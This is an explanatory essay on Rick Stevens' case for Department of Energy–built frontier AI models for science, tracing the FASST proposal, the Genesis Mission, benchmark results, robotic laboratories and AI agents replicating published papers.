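# Rick Stevens' case for publicly built frontier AI models for science

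## Who Rick Stevens is and what he asked the government to build

Rick Stevens, who heads computing research at Argonne National Laboratory, wants the US Department of Energy (DOE) to build the world's most powerful AI systems for science. He proposed this to a Senate committee on 7 September 2023. In his written statement, *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (2023), he said building them would require an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

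Rick Stevens joined Argonne National Laboratory in 1982. He is its associate laboratory director for computing, environment and life sciences, and a professor of computer science at the University of Chicago. According to his official Argonne biography, *Rick Stevens*, he has led work there in supercomputing, data science and AI, with research on cancer, infectious disease and radiation biology.

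Stevens' own laboratory, Argonne, stood to gain from the programme. It would help build the models, and it runs one of the supercomputers that could train them. The first version of the U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a bill to fund the idea, would have put at least eight AI centres in DOE laboratories, each with at least $30 million a year. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but he is speaking partly as an applicant when he says that only DOE can do the job. He has been fairly open about that. Taylor's *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* (2023) quotes him using the phrase "the pitch that we're making".

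### The laboratories, the computers and the models

DOE funds 17 national laboratories, which grew out of the Manhattan Project and employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the AI Act. The department also has 34 user facilities, large shared instruments such as particle accelerators and X-ray sources. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear weapons. So the department holds classified weapons data as well as open scientific data, and Stevens' proposal covers both.

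The laboratories also own some of the fastest computers in the world. DOE's $1.8 billion Exascale Computing Project led to the first American exascale computer, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. An exascale computer performs at least one exaflop, or a billion billion arithmetic operations per second. Machines at Argonne and at Lawrence Livermore in California were to follow. Scientists use such computers mainly for simulation, using equations to predict how a plasma, a climate or a warhead will behave. The same hardware can train AI models, which is a large part of why Stevens thinks DOE is the right agency to build them.

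He wants to train foundation models on them. These are large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. During training, a model processes trillions of tokens, or small units of data, over many weeks. A token in a chatbot is usually a piece of a word, but in a model for science it could also be a piece of a measurement, a molecule or the output of a simulation. As the model processes tokens, the training software keeps adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The largest models have a trillion parameters or more.

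Stevens diagrammed the whole plan on a slide he prepared for a DOE advisory committee in May 2024, under the title *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology*. Training on text, computer code and datasets from 15 fields, ranging from mathematics to manufacturing, produces two groups of foundation models, one for open science and one for national security. Specialists then tune copies of the models for particular jobs, such as designing a material or running an experiment. He had told the Senate that a single science model could serve hundreds or thousands of such applications.

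### The campaign, 2019 to 2024

The effort began with seven "town halls" on AI for science, energy and national security, which Stevens and colleagues at other laboratories organised from 2019. Over 1,300 scientists and engineers took part, from all 17 laboratories, more than 30 universities and dozens of companies. In 2020 an advisory committee to DOE's Office of Science recommended a major programme in the area.

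Foundation models moved to the front of the plan only with the workshops of 2022. Stevens lists on his slides what had changed in three years: language models such as ChatGPT had appeared, AI had predicted the shapes of a billion proteins, programs had started to write code, and the first exascale machines were arriving. The field was also moving from many narrow models towards a few general ones, and the organisers regrouped the workshops to match. The result was a 200-page report in 2023, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, with Stevens among its lead organisers. It proposed six areas of work:

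- foundation models that draw scientific knowledge together and help to form hypotheses;
- surrogate models, which are fast AI approximations of slow simulations;
- inverse design, where a scientist starts from the properties wanted and works back to a material or molecule;
- prediction and control of complicated systems such as reactors, power grids and accelerators;
- autonomous discovery, where AI directs robots that do the experiments;
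- software engineering, including the translation and tuning of old scientific code.

Foundation models are only one of the six items, though Taylor notes that the report's writers thought them hard enough to need a "moonshot" level of effort. By May 2024 Stevens was giving them much more weight. He thought powerful enough foundation models could probably drive many of the other uses, directly or indirectly, but he warned his audience not to think only about foundation models.

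Then the laboratories took the report to Congress. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, organised a briefing for the whole Senate in July 2023, and Stevens took part. That summer Stevens described his talks with Congress to DOE's advisory committee on computing, and said the effort "could be several times or more the scale" of the Exascale Computing Project. He also said that DOE was probably not the right body to lead on monitoring and regulating AI.

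Funding was already an obvious problem. Congress had just capped federal spending, and both chambers proposed to cut the budget of DOE's computing research programme by 5 percent, to just over $1 billion. Stevens hoped for a special appropriation as early as fiscal year 2024, perhaps in a sequel to the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Dan Reed, who chaired the committee, said that emergency money outside the normal budget process was the only viable option.

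Stevens gave the fullest account of what he wanted in his September testimony. He proposed that DOE's science, weapons and applied energy programmes work as one coordinated effort, through a network of AI research clusters that laboratories, universities and companies would run together. The laboratories would be "a primary developer" of AI models for science and national security. He said that leading AI groups had about 1,000 people working on a small number of models, so a few grants to scattered teams would not be enough. He supported scientists using commercial AI where it was the best tool, but thought it fell short on specialised data, reliability and security. He gave the senators no dollar figure. He told them it was "quite possible" that sufficiently powerful AI could bring a century's worth of progress in ten years.

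On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, directed DOE to work with outside partners on foundation models for science, energy and national security. On 10 November Stevens and others announced the Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC), an international group for building very large AI models for science, with founding partners in the United States, Japan and Europe. According to the press release, Business Wire's *New International Consortium Formed to Create Trustworthy and Reliable Generative AI Models* (2023), training a model with a trillion parameters would occupy even one of the largest computers for months, so the work needs big teams from several institutions, and the founders wanted a way for those teams to cooperate.

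DOE adopted the idea as official policy in May 2024, naming it Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). David Turk, the deputy energy secretary, announced it at an AI exhibition in Washington. He asked the audience to imagine something like ChatGPT, except that "it speaks physics and chemistry" (Axios, *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*, 2024). Stevens argued for FASST later that month. He said the United States led in commercial AI, but its government was investing too little in frontier AI that was neither commercial nor military. He also said the government had concentrated on reducing the risks of AI when it should also have been seeking an advantage from it.

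### What Congress did with FASST

Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the Department of Energy AI Act on 10 July 2024. It would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. The $12 billion total was between six and seven times the cost of the Exascale Computing Project, in line with what Stevens had told the advisory committee. The bill followed the laboratories' plan closely. It divided FASST into the same four parts as Stevens' slides (training data, computing platforms, models and applications) and required DOE to write a strategic plan consistent with the 2023 report. Six days later DOE published its own details of the programme, promising the "world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems". Dabbs (2024) pointed out in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* that the department needed Congress to pay for them.

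Congress did not pass the bill. The Senate energy committee approved a rewritten version in November 2024 that kept FASST but removed the $2.4 billion a year and the guaranteed sum for each AI centre. The last action listed on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Department of Energy AI Act*, is the bill's placement on the Senate calendar on 21 November 2024, and neither chamber voted on it before that Congress ended. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as defunct.

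In May 2024 Schumer and a small group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy that called for $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. Stevens devoted a slide to the proposal that month, and in September he included it alongside the $12 billion bill in a longer version of *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology*. The two figures were not equivalent, because the roadmap was a set of recommendations covering many agencies, with no legal force. Congress has not appropriated money on that scale.

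### The Genesis Mission

The idea returned under a new name on 24 November 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a national programme of AI for science that DOE is in charge of carrying out. The order compares the Mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to Morrison Foerster's legal summary, *Executive Order Establishes "Genesis Mission" to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. McKenzie reported for the American Institute of Physics that DOE wants American scientists and engineers to be twice as productive, and their work to have twice the impact, within a decade. That aim is ambitious, but far smaller than a century of progress in ten years.

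Stevens has a senior role in the Genesis Mission. The organisers of an online talk in February 2026, *Decoding the Genesis Mission* (2026), introduced him as "a key architect" of the Mission. Event hosts tend to overstate speakers' roles, so his formal position is better evidence. The Department of Energy's *ModCon Townhall 040326 Slides* (2026) list him as director of ModCon, the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which brings together all 17 laboratories with companies and universities. ModCon turns raw scientific data into training sets, builds shared software for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and evaluates models. Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon* calls the consortium the "cornerstone" of the Mission's work on models and data. Argonne leads the consortium, so the laboratory did gain from the Mission, much as one would have expected in 2023.

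The government's plan matches most of the design Stevens proposed. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* describes a single platform that would join the laboratories' supercomputers to secure cloud computing, scientific datasets and "domain-specific foundation models". AI agents would use it to test hypotheses and automate research. Nearly all of this is in the testimony or the 2024 slides, but the order covers a narrower range of subjects. Stevens' slides sketched 11 foundation models, including one for environmental and climate science and another for carbon management. Neither subject is among the order's six priority domains, which are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors. The resemblance doesn't prove that whoever drafted the order worked from Stevens' slides, because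 hundreds of people had contributed to the laboratories' plan and it had been public for more than two years.

The government has adopted much less of the proposed funding. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, half of what the 2024 bill would have authorised annually for FASST, and both chambers of Congress rejected the request. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, a Senate draft from November 2026 would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work, roughly a fifth of the FASST figure. In early December 2026, DOE was still running on stopgap funding at the previous year's level, which was due to expire on the 11th. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the Mission, told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding".

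The Mission still had 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), and about 15 federal agencies have together committed more than $5 billion. But Reed's 2023 worry that the ordinary budget had no room for a programme like this remains. Gil has had to deny reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

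The other large difference is who supplies the AI. Stevens wanted DOE to build the most powerful systems itself, with companies as partners. Companies have committed $2.5 billion to Genesis, and Wilkinson reports that this includes computing power, tokens and access to their models. DOE scientists are therefore doing part of the Mission's work on the commercial systems that Stevens told the Senate would not be enough.

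## Why Stevens says commercial models are not enough

In his Senate statement, Stevens addressed the objection that DOE could just use commercial systems such as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. He agreed that researchers should use commercial systems "as much as possible", provided they are the best tool and the work isn't too sensitive for an outside company to see. He expected companies to release versions that protected users' data better, and he wanted laboratories to adopt those where suitable.

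Stevens then gave three reasons for going beyond commercial models: specialised data, trust and security. Elsewhere in the statement, he also argued for a public programme on the grounds that the United States has to lead other countries in AI and that the government needs its own experts to judge the risks.

### What commercial models can do in 2026

In May 2024 Stevens showed his audience that scientists working in materials chemistry, physics and quantum information had found GPT-4 "knowledgeable, frequently wrong, and interesting to talk to". The best models of late 2026 are wrong much less often, at least on calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring specialty considerably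 longer. One problem required adapting a published black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four, which took an author of the original paper about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own code, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

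The result has some weaknesses. Each model attempted the set only once, and answers may have leaked because some of the experts had used AI tools on their own problems. More importantly, an expert had already picked each problem and made sure it had an answer, which is often the harder part of research.

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested much more of the research process. For the test, 42 physicists turned their own past projects into 56 tasks. The AI gets a short brief, like one a supervisor might give a new student, and has to read the literature, plan and do the work, and write a paper. It passes only if its numbers are right and the paper meets every essential requirement the physicist set. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27 percent. Physicists who reviewed GPT-6 Astra's attempts found that nearly half of the failures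 involved careless reasoning and about a third involved poor scientific intuition, while gaps in physics knowledge were rarely the cause.

By Stevens' own rule, DOE physicists should be using commercial models for many calculations, though they can't yet hand a whole project over to them. This limitation isn't obviously a reason for DOE to build a different model, because more scientific data might not fix careless reasoning.

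### Specialised data

Stevens told the Senate that DOE has thousands of times more scientific data than the largest AI models train on. The data comes from experiments and simulations in dozens of fields. He said commercial systems "will never be deeply trained" on it, and concluded that if scientists want a model that really understands scientific data, DOE will have to build it.

The claim about size is about right when measured in bytes. Stevens' slides refer to many hundreds of petabytes of scientific data. He put the training set of Llama 3, Meta's 2024 open-weight model, at about 15 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at roughly four bytes per token of text. A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, so DOE's holdings are several thousand times larger.

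The gap is much smaller when measured in tokens, the units a model learns from. Stevens' target was 1,000 trillion tokens over five years, about 67 times the figure for Llama 3, but DOE did not have those tokens yet. Getting that many tokens from many hundreds of petabytes would be one token for every several hundred bytes stored.

Most of the bytes drop out because scientific data is repetitive and hard to read without its context. A detector may record thousands of nearly identical images, most of them background. A simulation may save the state of a plasma at every step, even though each state differs only slightly from the last. Many measurements mean little without the instrument's settings, which may be in a separate logbook. So people have to gather, clean and label the data, and choose an encoding that preserves the physics. Stevens called this work "labor and inference intensive",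 meaning that it requires many staff and heavy use of AI models. He expected about 100 trillion tokens in the first few years. He also warned that data preparation would hold up the whole effort if the tokens did not arrive on schedule.

Stevens' figures by field look like early planning guesses, and he put a question mark after the total. He assigned 100 trillion tokens each to accelerators, cosmology, fusion, manufacturing and reactors, which together make up half the total. Climate gets 90 trillion, biology and chemistry 35 trillion each, and computer science only 3 trillion. Mathematics gets 42 trillion, nearly three times what Llama 3 was trained on. People have written far less mathematics than that, so software would presumably have to generate most of it.

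It's also unclear how much 67 times more tokens would help. A trillion tokens of accelerator readings doesn't contain the same information as a trillion tokens of text, and commercial models already contain much of what scientists have published. When Chandra and colleagues repeated their test without web search, GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. They concluded that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. But a calculation with a neat answer doesn't test whether a model can interpret raw measurements from a fusion experiment, so Stevens' claim about missing data still looks plausible for that kind of work.

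His conclusion that DOE must therefore build the model is weaker. DOE controls much of this data, so whether companies "never" train on it is partly up to DOE. It could let a company train on the unclassified part, or take an existing model and train it further. *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation*, a study for DOE by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, takes an intermediate position. According to a summary by Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM supercomputing manager, the study counts unique data among DOE's advantages and recommends that the department invest in foundation models in areas of strategic importance. It also says DOE can draw on industry's advances and should seek industrial partners. The study recommends large data facilities that many researchers could share, as they do X-ray sources. Such facilities would be useful whoever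 trains the models.

### Trust and reliability

DOE wants to use AI for jobs where mistakes are dangerous, such as operating complex or life-critical systems. Stevens argued that these jobs need very accurate models "whose training data is known" and whose outputs scientists can validate at scale. Companies usually keep their training data secret, so he thought their models would not meet these requirements.

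A scientist who knew what was in the training data could check whether a model had already seen the answers to a test, which would have settled the doubt about leaks in TheoPhysEval. She could also see whether her question involved temperatures or materials far outside anything in the data, where she should trust the answer less.

Validating a model's outputs means comparing its predictions with measurements it hasn't seen, then working out how large the errors are and when they occur. Scientists can and must do this whether the training data is secret or public. They can't leave it to the model. You et al. found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes checked a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result, so the check couldn't catch the error.

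A model built by DOE would have this problem too. Taylor quotes a statement in the laboratories' own 2023 report that the "black box" nature of AI models "confounds our ability to validate the results". One of Stevens' slides lists sensible goals for trustworthy AI, including reproducible results, consistency with the known laws of physics where required, and the ability to justify conclusions. It also lists two open questions: how to compare the behaviour of different models and how to assess their scientific knowledge thoroughly. DOE needs good tests for both, and it could develop them without training a frontier model.

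To trust a model, scientists need it to be open, with parameters they can keep and rerun and training data they can inspect. A university or a company could release such a model, but DOE might be unable to, at least for the national security model in Stevens' plan, because most scientists could never inspect classified training data. Existing open-weight models only partly meet this need, since developers often publish the parameters but not the data. They are also weaker than closed models. The best open-weight model in FrontierPhysics, Kimi K3.1 Pro, passed 6.5 percent of its attempts.

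Stevens could fairly reply that companies have little reason to publish the training data of their best models. If scientists need a model that is both at the frontier and fully open, the public will probably have to pay for it. This is a good argument for funding openness, but the government could also make openness a condition of a contract.

### Security

Stevens said DOE must have the most powerful models in "secure enclaves where they can be developed, used, and evaluated". Development, use and evaluation are separate needs. To use a model at a secure site, a laboratory only has to install and run a finished copy, which could have been trained anywhere.

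DOE's weapons laboratories have since done this with a commercial model. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico announced an agreement to run OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network, and by August it was running OpenAI's o3 model there for national security research, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Researchers at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two weapons laboratories, share the machine. Livermore also made Anthropic's Claude available to its whole staff of about 10,000 in July 2025, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists*. These announcements come from the parties themselves and give little evidence of how useful the models have been, but they show that DOE doesn't need to build a model to use one on a classified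 network.

Commercial models installed at secure sites don't give DOE a model trained on classified data. Scientists can ask an installed model about a document, but that is different from training it on decades of weapons tests and simulations. If the weapons programme needs such a model, someone has to train it inside a secure site, or at least train an existing model further there. This part of the security argument still holds, but it applies much more to the national security model than to the one for open science.

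Events in 2026 gave Stevens another argument, that a laboratory can suddenly lose access to a commercial model. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons (PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The dispute affected DOE because, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), Claude was in use or on trial at Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley. A spokesperson for the NNSA, DOE's nuclear weapons agency, said the department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology (Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*).

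Then on 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. The company said this forced it to withdraw them for everyone, and the restrictions lasted until the end of the month, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

Depending on one supplier is risky, but the government caused both interruptions. If DOE owned its models, it would not have to argue over a supplier's terms, but a president could still order it to stop using the models. Laboratories can also protect themselves more cheaply by using several suppliers and keeping a copy of an open-weight model in reserve.

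### Competition with other countries

Stevens told the senators that whichever country led in AI for science would also lead in scientific discovery, in turning discoveries into products, and in energy technology. He made a similar claim about security. He pointed to Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi, as a sign that other countries were catching up, but China was the main worry. He said hard numbers on China's public investment in AI were difficult to get, but gave estimates of $2 billion to $9 billion for 2023 and up to $26 billion by 2026.

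At the hearing, Joe Manchin, the committee's chairman, compared the $26 billion with about $3.3 billion a year from the US government. According to Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, he called the larger figure "Chinese AI investments" but did not say it was all public money. If it included spending by Chinese companies, he should have counted American companies' spending too, which would have made the United States look much stronger.

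Stevens was more careful in 2024, when he granted that the United States already led in commercial AI and said it fell short in non-commercial systems. That shortfall is a serious problem only if leadership in AI for science is partly separate from leadership in AI generally, which was easier to believe in 2023. General commercial models can now do expert calculations in physics, so American scientists get part of the lead he wanted through access to American companies' products.

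The case for more public spending is still reasonable. Companies have little reason to prepare cosmology data or tune a model for a particle accelerator, because few customers would pay for it. But a government can fund such work without owning the result, for example by paying for data preparation, buying computing time for universities or hiring companies to train the models. At the hearing Stevens said that DOE was "the only agency that can do this", because it had all the resources in one place. That compares DOE with other agencies, but doesn't show that it would do the job better than a company under contract.

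The goals of competition and openness are also in some tension. If DOE published an excellent science model for anyone to download, Chinese laboratories could use it too. DOE could restrict access to keep the American advantage, but that would limit the checking that Stevens wanted for the sake of trust.

### Judging the risks of other developers' models

Stevens also thought DOE could serve as a "trusted neutral party" that assesses the risks of AI models built by others. In his slides, he added that regulators will need expert advice from people outside the industry they regulate. He wanted DOE to develop the assessment methods and hand them to regulators, and he thought DOE probably shouldn't lead the regulation itself.

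Stevens' main fear was that a small group working in secret, with powerful enough AI, could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. He told the senators that more than 1,000 language models were in circulation in the United States and more than 100 in China. That was far too many for people to check, so DOE would use supercomputers and other AI systems to test them automatically. By May 2024 he counted over 600,000 models, though only a handful were large. He also said developers were getting the same abilities out of smaller models, which makes dangerous ones easier to build.

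DOE has access to classified information that companies lack. David Turk, the deputy energy secretary, told the same hearing that industry can't know all the risks, because much of the relevant information is classified. A company can't easily test whether its chatbot reveals nuclear weapons secrets if its staff aren't allowed to know them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made DOE, through the NNSA, the lead agency for reducing AI-related chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

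The NNSA has since done this kind of work on a model it didn't build. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA experts were trying to get Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help with harmful uses such as developing nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders can't judge how good the tests were. Anthropic's *Genesis Mission partnership* says the company and the NNSA also developed a nuclear risk classifier together. Los Alamos worked with OpenAI to assess the o1 model's reasoning.

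An assessor would learn something from building models. Stevens told the senators that nobody yet knew how to make AI reliably follow human values, and called this "a fundamental research task". Researchers working on it need to train models and see how their behaviour changes, but many such experiments can be done with models well below the frontier. For the largest commercial systems, an assessor mainly needs access, computing power and people who know what to look for. Access may be the hardest to secure, because a company can refuse it unless the law requires it, and a group working in secret won't offer it. DOE could at least test the published models that such a group might start from.

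Building frontier models could also make DOE less neutral. It would evaluate competitors' models alongside its own, and might be tempted to find fault with theirs or judge its own too leniently. It already has a milder conflict of interest, since its laboratories are customers of the companies whose models they test.

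## How the models were meant to speed up discovery and run laboratories

Stevens made four claims about speed to the Senate in 2023, some much bolder than others. The most modest was that AI had already made some simulations at least 100 times faster, including those used for weather prediction and the electronic structure of molecules. The other three were forecasts. He said AI would speed up discovery "by 10 times or more" in some cases. He said AI and robots together could raise the throughput of experiments by many orders of magnitude, and that some people imagined "science factories" working on new drugs and semiconductors. Finally, he said science could make a century of progress in ten years, which is also a tenfold speed-up, but for science as a whole.

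The claim about simulations is the best supported, but it does little to show that DOE needs frontier models. In the AIwire interview *Argonne's Rick Stevens on Energy, AI, and a New Kind of Science*, Stevens named a weather model called Stormer as his favourite application. It can produce a ten-day forecast in a few minutes, orders of magnitude faster than programs that solve the equations of the atmosphere, with similar or better accuracy. But Stormer only predicts weather, and a laboratory can build a fast, narrow model like this without first building a frontier model.

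Argonne National Laboratory has since suggested a smaller speed-up. In its slides on the Genesis Mission (2026), it asks what ten-year problem 200 people could solve in two years with unlimited frontier AI, an exascale computer and robotic laboratories running day and night. That would be a fivefold speed-up on a few chosen problems.

### From the literature to the next experiment

In his 2024 slides, Stevens described uses for foundation models at nearly every stage of research. A search for a metal-organic framework that captures carbon dioxide shows how these stages fit together. These frameworks are porous crystals made of metal clusters joined by organic molecules. *Agentic Discovery* (Pauloski, Chard and Foster, 2025) uses this example to describe a loop of cooperating AI agents.

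The model starts by reading a very large number of papers and extracting what they report, such as which metals people have tried and how much gas each material held. It can misread a paper or repeat an error in one, and it can only read papers it has access to. In *Building the Future of AI*, Stevens (2026) estimated that ten DOE laboratories had published about 250,000 papers since 2000, of which only about 100,000 were freely available.

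Next it proposes a hypothesis, for example that a particular organic molecule will make the pores hold more gas. Stevens hoped models would also do inverse design, working back from a desired property. A proposal can fail because nobody can make the material, or because it is too close to what people have already tried. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked working scientists to evaluate AI on a large scale and stated their conclusion in the paper's title, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*.

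To test the hypothesis, the model writes a protocol for robots: which chemicals to mix, in what amounts, how long to heat them and what to measure. Published methods often leave out details that an experienced chemist would fill in, so a protocol can look complete and still not work. It can also be dangerous, so Pauloski and colleagues would have a separate agent check that every action is safe and legal. Argonne National Laboratory has got further with simulated experiments, where mistakes do less harm. Its *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that carry out complex materials simulations from start to finish.

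Then the model reads the results and decides whether they support the hypothesis. It may reach the right answer for a bad reason. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes a coding agent that tried to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in simulated detector data. In 4 of 20 attempts, its result looked right but relied on faulty reasoning that failed when conditions changed. The same happened in 4 of 8 attempts with two other frontier models.

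Finally, the model chooses the next experiment, either refining a promising material or trying something quite different. Any earlier mistake affects what the robots do next. If each of the five steps went right 90 percent of the time and nothing caught the errors, only 59 percent of cycles would be error-free. To address this, Stevens wanted AI systems to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, so that people know which ones to check. He told AIwire that this was still a huge area of research.

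### The limit set by the slow steps

Stevens raised the most important objection to his own forecasts in a 2025 talk. Stevens (2025), in *Reinventing Discovery*, said that AI was bringing extraordinary speed-ups in generating hypotheses, running simulations and interpreting data, but that these would run into bottlenecks in chemistry, fabrication and field observation. He compared this with Amdahl's law, a rule in computing for how much a whole program gains when only part of it runs faster:

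S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI accelerates, s is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole project.

If AI did half the work of a project 100 times faster, the project would go only about twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would go exactly twice as fast. For a tenfold gain, or a century's progress in ten years, AI would have to do about 91 percent of the work of science 100 times faster. At the same speed, it would have to do about 81 percent to meet Argonne's fivefold goal, and about half to meet DOE's official goal for the Genesis Mission, a doubling.

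This is why robots matter so much to Stevens' case. If AI makes half the work 100 times faster and robots make the other half 5 times faster, the whole project goes about 9.5 times faster. Even a modest speedup of the slower half shortens the project far more than another large speedup of the half AI has already accelerated.

Pauloski and colleagues give the example of MOFA, their software for designing metal-organic frameworks. It has identified thousands of stable candidates per hour, many orders of magnitude faster than people could make and test them. But chemists still have to make the materials and people have to carry results from one stage to the next, so the search as a whole is little faster. Pauloski and colleagues think human decisions are increasingly the bottleneck and want agents to make more of them. That would reduce the delays between stages, but not the time it takes to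 grow a crystal.

The formula assumes that the project involves the same work as before. A model that chose better experiments could reach the answer in 20 attempts instead of 200, which would shorten the slow part too. Stevens seems to have had this in mind when he told AIwire that the aim was to "build a better crank" as well as to turn it faster. AI can also help a laboratory run more projects at once, which raises its output without making any single project quicker.

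BigDATAwire's *TPC25 Provides Glimpse at Future of AI-Powered Science* (2025) reports that Stevens asked the Trillion Parameter Consortium's July 2025 conference what one scientist could do with 1,000 AI agents, each with the equivalent of an IQ of 140. The agents could read, calculate and write a great deal, but if the scientist had only one furnace, it would limit how many of their experiments could be run at once.

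He also estimated that each researcher would need about two to four GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, for an assistant that works about 100 times faster than a person (AIwire's *TPC 2025 Session Overview*). FASST aimed to support 20,000 users by fiscal year 2030, so they would need 40,000 to 80,000 GPUs. Aurora, Argonne's exascale computer, has about 60,000. The estimate is rough and seems to leave out the simulations the assistants would start, but it suggests that computing power for the assistants would not be the main obstacle to a tenfold speed-up.

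### What robotic laboratories have done

The best-known test of an autonomous laboratory at a DOE site is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. Software suggests recipes based on published ones and tries others when those fail. In November 2023 the Berkeley team reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described them as new.

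Other chemists soon disputed this. A group that included Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London analysed the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less neatly than the software had assumed. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley work, granted that a person could analyse the samples better, but defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The robots clearly worked fast, but the lab was weak at interpreting the results, and speed is not much use if it misidentifies what it makes.

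In 2025 an Argonne team reported a result that is easier to check, because anyone with the equipment can repeat the process and measure the product. Their robotic laboratory, Polybot, makes thin films of electrically conductive plastic. It varied seven settings, measured each film, and used the measurements to choose the next settings. The best recipes gave films with an average conductivity above 4,500 siemens per centimetre, which is high for this kind of material.

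Polybot's success is good evidence that a machine can run the loop when the goal is numerical and the possible actions are known in advance. It is weaker evidence for Stevens' plan, because Polybot chose its experiments with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that doesn't need a frontier model. Its main result is also a better film, and we can't tell from it how much faster the work went than it would have with people in charge.

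### Replicating published papers

In 2026 Stevens began testing agents on the more limited job of repeating published research. He collected the freely available papers from DOE laboratories, set aside those that needed physical experiments, and had his agents pick papers at random from the rest. He gave them about the same assignment he gives graduate students in training. For each paper, an agent makes a plan, finds the data and software, writes any missing code, runs the calculations and compares its results with the published ones. About 20 agents usually work at once, with access to some of Argonne's largest computers. The system can run on OpenAI's GPT models, so this work doesn't require DOE to have its own frontier model.

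By the time of his talk, which OpenAI posted in July, the agents had worked through about 200 papers. They scored about 7.5 out of 10 for how much of a paper they covered and about 8 for how closely their results agreed with it. They did best on theory papers, some of which they replicated perfectly. They could almost always reproduce a paper that had open code, public data and calculations small enough for a workstation. They often failed when the original used proprietary software or needed enormous computing power.

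These scores are encouraging but not very reliable. Agents wrote the scoring rules and another agent applied them. The agents could also see the published answers throughout, which made it much easier to notice a mistake and try again. A scientist doing new research would not have that help. In one combustion study, the agents' first simulations did not ignite because they had set up the wrong kind of flow. They eventually found a better version of the code and reproduced the published result after a couple of hundred hours of GPU time.

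The agents also found errors in papers. In one case an agent emailed the authors for a missing data file, received it, and still could not reproduce one of the results. Stevens told it to look for a mistake by the authors. After about a hundred attempts it found a mistake that reproduced their figures exactly. He now thinks journals should make this kind of replication part of peer review. That could be very useful, but a failed replication would not be enough to reject a paper. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that another replication agent, Faraday, failed to replicate several papers even though its developers were confident the results were sound.

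Stevens next planned to have the agents try to reproduce 1,000 papers in ten days, and expected them to succeed with 70 to 85 percent. His larger aim was to estimate how much AI the whole department would need. He had used about 20 billion tokens on the first hundred or so papers, or about 200 million each. He guessed that original research would take 10 to 30 times as much effort, or 2 to 6 billion tokens per paper. He estimated that making DOE's 40,000 scientists and engineers two to five times as productive would take around 100 trillion tokens a year. That would be enough for roughly 17,000 to 50,000 new papers a year, while the ten laboratories have averaged about 10,000 a year since 2000.

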